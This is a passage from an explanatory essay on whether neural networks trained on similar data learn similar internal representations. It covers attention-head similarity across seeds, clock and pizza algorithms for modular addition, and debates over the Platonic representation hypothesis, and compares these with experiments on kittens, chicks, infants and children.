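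Bali and colleagues compared attention heads, the components that set how much information each word receives from each earlier word. For a given prompt, a head produces a table of these amounts. They gave two networks the same 100 prompts, compared each head's tables with those of every head in the same layer of the other network, and kept the best match. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 may overstate the similarity, since it is an average of best matches and tables of positive numbers always overlap somewhat. Allowing matches between different layers raised the similarity only slightly.

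When Bali and colleagues disabled heads one at a time, those that varied most between seeds tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, was much more stable across seeds than the heads that fed into it. Bali and colleagues measured the two with different scores, so we can't say exactly how much more stable it was, but networks with different heads seem to have built up similar totals.

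Heads also became more alike across seeds when training included weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, though the models' accuracy hardly changed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a much simpler kind of network that suggests a reason. Suppose a network has to store a fruit's size and brightness and reproduce both. It can multiply size by 4 on the way in and by 1/4 on the way out, and leave brightness unchanged. A second network can rescale brightness this way instead and leave size unchanged. Both reproduce every fruit perfectly, but the distances between stored fruits depend mostly on size in the first network and mostly on brightness in the second.

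Weight decay will make these networks more alike, but training them on more fruit won't, because neither is making any mistakes. Weight decay favours settings with a small sum of squared weights. Storing size at four times its value gives a sum of 4² + (1/4)², or about 16.1, while storing it at its true value gives 1² + 1², or 2. Both networks therefore drift towards the same scale.

When Shi and colleagues trained networks of this simple kind without weight decay, none of their 48 pairs agreed closely on distances or neighbours, however many examples they used. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. But all 96 pairs of image classifiers trained on 250,000 images without weight decay agreed on which pictures were neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not do so reliably. The theorem shows that identical data can leave the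 distances undetermined, but not that this happens in every real network.

### The clock and the pizza

Attention heads are difficult to interpret, so it is hard to tell whether two networks with different heads are doing different things. Researchers can say more about networks trained on very simple tasks. A popular one is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 7 + 8 = 3.

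In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did such sums. It had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the "clock" later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and found that other networks used a different one. On a 12-hour face, where each hour is 30 degrees, the clock procedure has three steps:

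1. Place 7 at 210 degrees and 8 at 240 degrees, and record each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle.
2. Multiply the coordinates together to find the position whose angle is the sum. For angles α and β, cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and there is a similar formula for the sine. The sum here is 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees.
3. Choose the number nearest to that position, which is 3.

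The "pizza" procedure starts with the same circle but never multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other:

1. Place 7 and 8 on the circle as before.
2. Average their coordinates. This gives the midpoint of the straight line between them, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 225 degrees.
3. Find which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the line from 45 to 225 degrees, so the answer is again 3.

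The pizza procedure has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The numbers 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, even though they add up to 10 and the first pair adds up to 8. The networks that Zhong and colleagues studied avoided this problem by using several circles with different spacings. Their numbers wrapped around at 59, so no two were exactly opposite. Two numbers 29 apart are about 177 degrees apart on a circle with ordinary spacing, but only about 6 degrees apart if the spacing is doubled.

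Zhong and colleagues could tell the procedures apart by how strongly a network preferred its answer. In the clock procedure, a candidate answer at angle γ gets the score cos(α + β − γ), which is highest for the right answer. In the pizza procedure, that score is multiplied by the absolute value of cos((α − β)/2), so the preference weakens as the two numbers get farther apart. The multiplier is 0.97 for 7 and 8, but 0.26 for 5 and 10, which also add up to 3. The right answer still scores highest, so both kinds of network gave the same answers to new sums, and a test that recorded only the answers would have missed the difference.

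All the networks trained on the same data. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could switch it from one procedure to the other, and some networks used both at once. A major factor was how freely the network could adjust its attention.

### One procedure or two?

Gavin McCracken and colleagues dispute this account in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. Each number from 0 to 11 has a unique pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The pair is 1 and 3 for 7, and 2 and 0 for 8. Adding the first remainders and wrapping around at 3 gives 0, and adding the second remainders and wrapping around at 4 gives 3. The only number from 0 to 11 with that pair is 3, which is also the sum of 7 and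 8 wrapped around at 12.

Because 59 is prime, a network can't use exact remainders. McCracken and colleagues found that groups of units instead respond to sets of roughly evenly spaced numbers. Each group rules out some answers, and together the groups leave only the right one. The team reports this pattern in every kind of network they studied, including those earlier researchers had classified as clocks or pizzas.

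The two accounts are compatible. Two of these networks can differ in their individual units and in how they combine two positions on a circle, yet assemble an answer from partial clues in a similar way. At a more abstract level, both add numbers that wrap around at 59, which a person can also do with pencil and paper. Whether two networks have the same structure therefore depends on the level of description, and at a high enough level, any two learners that always give the same answers count as the same.

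Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a definition of "same algorithm" leads to absurd results if it doesn't name a level of description, so their definition includes one. They call two explanations of a network equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test for equivalence, they make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether the representations of one network's variants are closer to each other than to those of the other network.

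Sun and Toneva first tried their test on six hand-written procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting procedures. The test could therefore detect both that the sorting procedures differed and that they belonged to the same group. This is encouraging, but they knew the right answers in advance, which nobody does for a large language model.

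### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The networks discussed so far were trained on the same data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike even when they learn from different data, such as pictures for one and text for another. They suggested that all these networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things people perceive are shadows of a more fundamental world.

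Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect networks to end up with the same structure. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few. A larger network can represent more possibilities, so it has a better chance of finding the best one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

They also described an idealised case in which convergence is guaranteed. Suppose the world is a series of events, and a camera and a writer each record every event without losing any information. Two learners, one for the pictures and one for the words, practise telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs put together at random. If each learns as well as possible, it will give two observations a and b a similarity of

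log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

apart from a constant. Here P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of the separate observations and P(a, b) is the probability of both occurring together. Suppose apples turn up 10 per cent of the time, leaves 20 per cent of the time, and both together 6 per cent of the time. If they were unrelated, they would occur together 2 per cent of the time. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. The probabilities are the same for the words "apple" and "leaf" as for the pictures, so both learners arrive at the same similarities.

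Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so Huh and colleagues also needed evidence. Among the 78 image networks they compared, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. They scored each pair of networks by the average share of neighbours the two had in common. Better language models generally had higher scores with the image networks. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall was noise or a real difference.

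### Correcting for chance

A score of 0.16 is well above chance, because two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours (10/1,023). The chance level matters more for centred kernel alignment (CKA). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways larger networks can score higher without being more alike.

Larger models usually have more units in each layer, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. Depth can also raise the reported score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of an image network, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A deeper network has more layers to compare, and the best score tends to rise with the number of comparisons, even if every score is due to chance. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5,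 but the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that each picture had a random one. They calculated the best score over all the layers for each of many shuffles, and set a threshold t that random pairings would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is zero if the original score s is below t, and (s − t)/(1 − t) otherwise, so a perfect match still scores 1.

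They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same number of pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores did not rise steadily with model size. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More able language models matched the image models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

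*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is a global measure that depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts how many links two networks' trees have in common. This overlap survived the correction and generally rose with the models' ability. When the distances also had to match, the trend flattened at both scales. The paper concludes that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how strongly.

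In October, Shi and colleagues challenged both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats the local result.

They also found that the correction could remove the global trend. For example, if a small language model has a best score of 0.50 and a chance threshold of 0.30, its corrected score is 0.29. If a larger model has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.45, its corrected score is 0.18. The larger model scores higher before the correction but lower after it. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model's extra similarity was luck, because the threshold is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the best real score.

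The table shows how closely CKA scores followed model size in four families of language models, before and after the correction. A value of 1 means scores always rose with size, and −1 means they always fell.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, reversed or shrank in the three families where the chance threshold grew at least as fast as the original score. It survived in the fourth family, where the threshold didn't grow as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

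Their own results are fragile too. They had only three model sizes for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out luck. In BLOOMZ, changing how they prepared the activity levels before comparing middle layers moved the trend for CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. The trend for shared neighbours moved from 0.84 to −0.92, even though this had been the most dependable measure in the earlier studies.

The result also depends on the number of items compared. Earlier in 2026, A. Sophia Koepke and colleagues had reported that shared neighbours nearly vanish in much larger collections of pictures. Shi and colleagues also found that the typical overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 when they increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384. But in a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test is more demanding. The overlap expected by chance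 also fell, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the networks went from sharing about twice as many neighbours as chance would predict to about 14 times as many. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed fairly stable.

I think the local result preserves a substantial part of the original hypothesis. A network trained only on captions and one trained only on pictures share nearest neighbours far more often than chance would predict, and no one in this exchange disputes that. The evidence is much weaker that the networks share the same overall structure, or that their structures become more alike as models grow.

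### What training adds

Shuffling captions shows how similar two networks would look if their inputs were unrelated. It doesn't show how much of their similarity comes from learning, because two networks might arrange the same inputs alike before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested this by giving 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to language models from eight families. The trained models had an average CKA score of 0.61 with one another, while copies with random weights scored 0.86.

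Chance can't explain this difference. Usama and Chang also counted how many of each problem's five nearest neighbours two models had in common. Untrained models shared 59 per cent and trained models shared 44 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent expected by chance. They concluded that these models start out alike because their designs are similar, and that training makes them less alike. Untrained networks may also preserve much of the structure already in the text, such as which problems share words. Trained networks would then have to discard some of that structure to be useful, and they could do so in different ways.

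The trained models were also much more alike in earlier layers than in later ones. Usama and Chang identified the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict from a model's activity whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA score between models was 0.88 before that layer and 0.27 after it. The models seem to process a problem in similar ways at first but differ in how they produce an answer.

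Usama and Chang expected models that had converged on reality to be most alike on the problems they solved, but the models were more alike on the problems that most of them failed, with a score of 0.90 against 0.83. The pattern reversed in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods of calculation work, so models that get the right answer have to resemble each other. They call this explanation provisional because they thought of it after seeing the results.

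Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about training when they compared 162 image networks on 22,248 pictures of objects in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They broke down each network's table of similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions, rather than giving each pair of networks a single score. Every picture has a value on each dimension, so one dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things. They then measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other networks, on a scale where 0 is chance.

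The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension was well below the practical maximum. Untrained networks scored close to zero, which shows that training can create shared structure where there was little before. This doesn't contradict the finding about language models, because the two studies used different measures and kinds of input, and all of the language models were transformers.

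Mahner and colleagues also asked people what the pictures with the highest values on a dimension had in common. People could find no clear theme in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. Most of the most widely shared dimensions grouped pictures by meaning, such as food or animals. Networks with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted people's judgements of similarity.

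No single feature of the networks explained which ones shared more structure. Design made no reliable difference among networks trained to classify the same standard set of photographs, and neither did size or accuracy across the whole collection of networks. The task did matter within one group of 25 networks that had the same design and training pictures, where those trained to recognise objects or scenes shared the most and one trained to remove noise from pictures shared the least. The range of pictures also mattered, since a network trained only on faces shared about half as much as similar networks trained on varied objects.

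The dimensions that only one network had accounted for as much of that network's similarity structure as the shared dimensions did. Two image networks can therefore represent animals and food similarly and still differ in much of the rest of their structure.

### One set of statistics or one reality

Even perfect convergence between networks would not show what they had converged on. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge on the statistics of whatever produces their data, from a stronger one, in which they converge on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores can't support the stronger reading.

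The earlier figures for apples and leaves might come from a camera in an orchard. In a supermarket, apples and leaves might each be just as common but appear together only 1 per cent of the time. The ratio would fall from 3 to 0.5, and its logarithm from 1.1 to −0.7, so an ideal learner would place apples and leaves close together in the orchard and far apart in the supermarket, even though both cameras record the same world. A thousand networks trained on the orchard pictures could agree completely, but their agreement would partly reflect where the camera was. Similarly, agreement among networks trained on the internet may partly reflect what people like to photograph and write down.

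A defender of the hypothesis can reply that larger and more varied collections should reduce such accidents. That is plausible for apples, which people photograph in many places, but less so for things people rarely record or always record in the same way.

Landau and Keren also raise an older problem, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity usually occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If a pattern represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and its response to the horse is not an error. Comparing two networks doesn't solve the problem, because if the same horse causes the same pattern in both, their similarity score rises whether both have mistaken the horse for a dog or both correctly represent "dog or horse in poor light".

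According to one family of theories, a pattern represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from its history. In animals, that history is usually natural selection. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also counts learning and feedback, which would allow patterns in a neural network to represent things too. To find out what a pattern represents, researchers would then have to look at how the rest of the network uses it, as well as its distance from other patterns.

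In a small experiment, Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one language model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then used it on other models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 63 per cent expected from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the part of the activity that the classifier relied on, the models changed only 1.5 per cent of their answers in one version of the test and 5.5 per cent in another. The models shared some information about whether they were right, but it had little effect on their answers.

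## Does a network given an animal's or a child's experience learn what the animal or child learns?

A researcher can give two networks identical files, but two animals that are free to look around never see quite the same things. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein nearly matched what two animals saw by raising kittens in pairs. More recently, researchers have recorded or simulated what young animals and children see and hear, and trained networks on those recordings and simulations.

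### Kittens on a carousel

Held and Hein kept the kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, which each pair spent in a round enclosure with striped walls. A bar turned on a post in the middle, with one kitten at each end. One wore a harness and could walk and turn freely. The other rode in a basket, which chains moved to copy the walking kitten's movements. Both kittens saw the stripes go past in much the same way, but only the walking kitten caused the motion by its own steps.

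Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below it on one side and far below it on the other. The walkers always stepped down on the shallow side, while the riders chose the two sides about equally often. The riders also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. After two days of moving around freely in a lit room, the riders avoided the deep side and stretched out their paws.

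Kittens with closely matched visual input had therefore reached different conclusions about a new case. Held proposed that animals learn to use their sight by discovering how their own movements change what they see. A walking kitten's steps changed its view in a regular way, but a riding kitten's view changed independently of its leg movements. If signals about movement count as input, the two kittens' inputs did not match.

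The experiment also doesn't show whether the kittens differed in what they saw or only in how they responded to it. *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, a study of devices that replace one sense with another, points out that both groups may have had the same visual experiences, and that the riders may just not have learned which movements to make in response.

Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo explain in *Rediscovering Richard Held* (2020) that other researchers found the result hard to reproduce. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the riders had been bored. In 1988 they gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others start a motorised cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. None of these kittens walked during their time in the light, yet they could tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention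 could not.

Held's team had tried to rule out another explanation, that being carried made the kittens generally timid. They covered one eye while a kitten walked and the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the cliff test using the eye that had been open while it walked, and failed using the other. A timid kitten should have failed with both. But boredom could still explain the result, if the kitten paid less attention while riding.

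Experiments with adults are also inconclusive. Held found that people wearing prisms, which shifted everything to one side, corrected for the shift if they walked around but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they controlled it themselves. Other researchers reported that people could adapt without moving. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that the results conflict partly because "active" and "passive" cover several differences, such as who starts a movement, who controls it and who keeps track of it.

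Mice provide better evidence than the kittens that animals can differ internally because of how their movements relate to what they see. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, raised mice in virtual reality, where the scene either followed their movements normally or changed at random. Part of the visual cortex needed the normal link between movement and vision to develop its usual function. In an ordinary mouse, some of the activity there signals a mismatch between the animal's movement and what it sees. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that mice raised without the link lacked these signals until they first experienced it.

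### Chicks raised with one object

Newborn chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything they see from hatching. For a study published in 2013, Justin Wood raised 35 chicks in chambers with nothing to look at except two display walls. During the first week, each chick saw one virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see, which is called imprinting, and try to stay near it.

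In the second week, Wood showed each chick its own object on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the other. He used 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new to the chick, and counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. The chicks were correct on 79 per cent of trials with familiar views and 69 per cent with new ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The result is impressive because turning an object can change its image more than swapping it for another object does.

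In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual camera moved through it at random and took 10,000 pictures of each object from each range of views that the real chicks had grown up with. They then trained each network on one of these sets, which showed a single object from a single range of views.

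The networks received no labels at this stage. Some learned to compress a picture and reconstruct it. Others used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture, made for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Some contrastive methods also train the network to give different pictures dissimilar representations.

To test the networks, Lee and colleagues froze the networks' weights and used labels to train a simple classifier to identify the object from each network's activity. In the hardest test, the classifier learned from one range of views of each object and had to identify both objects from the other 11 ranges. The contrastive networks did about as well as the chicks. When the classifier learned from ten ranges, all the networks trained without labels equalled or beat the chicks.

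This result weakens the common claim that networks need vastly more data than animals do. If a brain takes in a new picture every tenth of a second, a chick receives 864,000 pictures in its first 24 hours of seeing. But the comparison was less even than the phrase "the same visual training data" suggests.

| | Chicks | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object seen in the first stage | One, from a 60-degree range of views | The same |
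| Movement | Went where they chose | Used pictures from a randomly moving camera |
| Order of views | Continuous | Ignored |
| Goal | Stay near the familiar object | Reconstruct pictures or match altered copies |
| Before the test | No experience of the other object | Labelled pictures of both objects |
| Starting point | An evolved brain, already active before hatching | Random weights in a layout chosen by engineers |

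The labelled pictures matter most, because a chick had to recognise its own object without ever having seen the alternative, whereas the classifier could use whatever distinguished the two. The altered copies also helped the networks. The training program treated differently coloured copies of a picture as alike, which trained the networks to ignore colour. The engineers supplied this inductive bias, and it has no obvious counterpart in the chamber.

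Similar percentages on new views don't show that chicks and networks succeed on the same views, either. An earlier study from the same laboratory had looked at this more directly. Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, used networks to predict how often chicks would choose correctly in each condition. They measured how similar each object on the walls was to the pictures of the chick's own object. If s is the similarity of the familiar object and u that of the unfamiliar one, the predicted chance of a correct choice is

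s^γ / (s^γ + u^γ),

where γ controls how decisively the chick chooses. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, the chance is 75 per cent if γ is 1 and 90 per cent if γ is 2.

The next table shows how well the predictions correlated with the chicks' scores when the program compared each test picture with every stored picture, as the memory learner in the orchard does. The highest correlation one could expect was about 0.75, because the chicks' behaviour varied.

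| How the network had learned | Correlation with chicks |
|---|---|
| No training, random weights | 0.44 |
| Labels for the two objects | 0.54 |
| Reconstructing pictures | 0.56 |
| Reconstructing pictures, with moderate pressure to find separate factors | −0.15 |
| Reconstructing pictures, with strong pressure to find separate factors | 0.00 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.65 |

All the trained networks had the same basic design and were trained on the same pictures, but those with different training goals made very different predictions. The untrained network's score also suggests that some of the resemblance to chicks came from the design rather than from learning.

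At 0.65, the contrastive network matched the chicks fairly closely in which new views were hard. However, Lee and colleagues had trained the networks on all 12 ranges of both objects, so views that were new to the chicks were familiar to the networks. They also weighted the network's 512 features to fit the chicks' behaviour, and the ugly duckling theorem implies that such weights can largely determine what counts as similar. Neither study compared the networks' representations with activity in the chicks' brains, so the evidence concerns how they handle new cases, not their internal structure.

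### Experience before birth

Chicks have already had a kind of visual input when they hatch. Before an animal has seen anything, cells in its retina fire spontaneously, and this activity spreads in retinal waves that help shape the visual system. An ordinary network has had no such input, so a newborn animal has a head start in any comparison between them.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tried to remove this difference. They generated 160,000 frames of artificial retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks, and used them to train small transformers. They trained each network to give similar representations to frames within 300 milliseconds of one another and different representations to frames farther apart.

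Pandey and colleagues then looked for three features that neuroscientists have found in newborn visual systems. Early stages respond to edges, later stages respond to shapes, and each stage combines information from a wider area of the image than the one before. To test the response to edges, they showed the networks lines at ten angles and checked whether lines at similar angles had similar representations. To test the response to shape, they showed the networks every combination of four shapes and four colours and checked which objects the networks grouped together.

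Untrained networks had none of the three features and grouped the objects by colour. After training on the waves, networks of all three sizes had all three and grouped the objects by shape. More frames generally made the features stronger. Networks trained on the frames in scrambled order resembled untrained ones.

The scrambling result bears on whether a learner treats the order of events as evidence. These networks did, because their training program was designed to make them do so, and animals seem to do something similar. In experiments that Pandey and colleagues cite, chicks had trouble learning to recognise an object from new angles if they had only seen it move in abrupt jumps. A network and an animal that share this bias could learn similar things from a smooth sequence of images but would learn little from the same images out of order.

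Of all the rearing studies, this one comes closest to comparing internal structure after similar input, but the comparison is coarse. The researchers compared the networks with general findings about several species rather than with recordings from chicks' brains, and measured sensitivity to edges against a table they had made themselves. Two visual systems can both respond to edges early and shapes later but still arrange particular objects quite differently. The preference for shape may also simply come from training on retinal waves, which have outlines but no colours, so the networks never needed to separate things by colour.

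Pandey and colleagues go further, arguing that if prenatal experience is sufficient to produce this organisation, we need not suppose that genes play a central part in directing it. A simulation can show that the waves are enough for a transformer, but a brain might get the same result in another way, or in several ways at once. Genes also help build the retina that produces the waves, so the input is partly inherited.

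### One child's eyes and ears

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used recordings of some of what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers extracted about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, which covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking life.

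Their network had one part for pictures and one for words. It learned by contrastive training, this time to give similar representations to a frame and the words spoken around the same moment. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the representations of the word and of pictures of balls should move closer together. The training data didn't indicate which part of a frame a word referred to, or whether it referred to anything in the frame.

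In the main test, the network had to choose which of four frames from the child's recordings matched a word. Over 22 categories, it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A version trained with the words and frames shuffled was right only 26.7 per cent of the time, so the network had learned from the pairing. CLIP, an older network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7 per cent.

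The network did much worse with pictures from outside the child's world. When it had to choose among photographs of single objects on plain backgrounds, its accuracy over 64 categories was about 35 per cent, so it could apply some words to new examples, but not reliably. The child didn't take these tests. Adults supplied the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with the ordinary use of the words, not with this particular two-year-old.

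A typical child of 25 months can say many words, combine some of them, ask for a ball that is out of sight, and learn what the ball does by throwing it. The network had no way to show any of these abilities. It was given only still frames and written transcripts, which leave out tone of voice and continuous movement. But it also had only about 1 per cent of the child's input, and it is hard to say how much of the gap more recordings would close. The study shows that very general methods can learn some links between words and objects from a child's input, but not that the child learned them in the same way.

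### The same cup, many times

The network has trouble with unfamiliar objects, but infants often have to learn a category from very few examples. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of the things her son saw that the family called "duck". Most of his experience came from three of them: a realistic toy mallard, a soap dish and a sweet dispenser shaped like Donald Duck.

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, checked whether this was typical. They examined 11,549 images from cameras worn by 14 infants, aged 7 to 11 months, during 87 mealtimes. For eight categories, including cups, spoons and chairs, they counted how often each individual object appeared. On average, the most common object made up 48 per cent of an infant's experience of its category, and the top three made up 78 per cent.

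That cup might be upright on a table in one image and upside down on the floor or half hidden behind a hand in another. Ramirez and colleagues linked the most similar images in each category in a network and found dense clusters with sparser connections between them, a pattern they called "lumpy". The network was more connected than they would have expected from chance or from the fact that images taken close together tend to look alike.

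To find out whether lumpiness helps, they built small training sets from pictures of animals' faces and computer models of objects. In a lumpy set, most pictures showed a few individuals from many angles, while in an even set every individual appeared equally often. They trained three kinds of image network on each set and tested them on new individuals. The lumpy sets gave slightly better results every time, which is surprising because engineers generally expect more variety to help.

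These networks didn't learn from the infants' own images, and they had labels for every picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network and an infant would agree. It is still relevant to where agreement comes from. When a child generalises from a handful of examples, many psychologists infer that the child has a strong inductive bias. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the way the examples resemble one another may be part of the explanation. If they are right, researchers who train a network on a large, evenly varied collection of photographs have removed something that helps infants. But the team measured resemblance mainly by comparing the colours of whole images, and they acknowledge that some other property of the infants' experience might be responsible.

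### Children and distorted pictures

Other studies compare children's responses to altered pictures with those of networks that had entirely different training. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five image networks. The pictures belonged to 16 categories, such as dogs, boats and clocks. Some had random black and white dots scattered over them, and others were distorted so that their contents looked smeared. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the children pointed to one of 16 icons to show what they had seen.

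Even the youngest children, aged 4 to 6, did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. The children made more mistakes than adults, but mostly in certain categories. For example, they recognised only 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97 per cent. Distortion harmed the children's performance, relative to how well they did on clear pictures, about as much as it harmed the adults'. Networks trained on between 14 million and 3.6 billion pictures sometimes did better than people.

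To see whether the children had had more practice than the networks, Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a person takes in. If each eye movement to a new point supplies a new image, children aged 13 to 15 have seen about 779 million. The largest network had processed 7.2 billion, about nine times as many, to reach a similar accuracy on distorted pictures. With other ways of counting, the answer changes. One network looked about as efficient as the children if repeated training on the same photograph was not counted.

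The researchers also measured whether two viewers tended to be right and wrong about the same pictures, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two viewers each judge 80 per cent of pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent by chance. If they instead agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

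On pictures with random dots, the average κ was 0.36 between people of different age groups, but only 0.13 between people and networks. A four-year-old was more likely to share an adult's mistakes than a network was, even when the network's accuracy was closer to the adult's. On pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, people of every age chose the shape in roughly 90 per cent of cases or more, while all five networks relied on shape less.

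Equal scores on new cases therefore didn't mean agreement about each case. The results also suggest that the children and adults used similar methods and that the networks used different ones, although errors are only indirect evidence of method. These networks date from 2022 or earlier and had a weak preference for shape. But in 2023 Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos turned image-generating networks into classifiers and found that one of them chose shape 99 per cent of the time. Its mistakes were also more like people's than those of earlier networks were.

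Estimates of how much experience a network would need have changed just as quickly. Huber and colleagues cite a 2021 calculation by Emin Orhan that networks would need millions of years of natural visual experience to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2023 Orhan estimated that networks might match people with no more experience than people have, if the networks were also larger and the images sharper. Both estimates were projections from much smaller experiments, so neither shows what a network would learn from a child's complete visual experience.

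### Questions and word order

Children also have to learn how words relate to one another in a sentence. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child could explain this with a rule that moves the first "is" in the sentence or one that moves the main clause's "is". Both rules give "Is the dog hungry?", so the child can't tell from simple questions which is right.

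The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry." Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while moving the main one gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Linguists have long argued that children hear few questions of this kind and yet choose the right rule. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama asked children aged three to five to form such questions. The children made mistakes, such as saying "is" too many times, but not the one that the word-order rule predicts.

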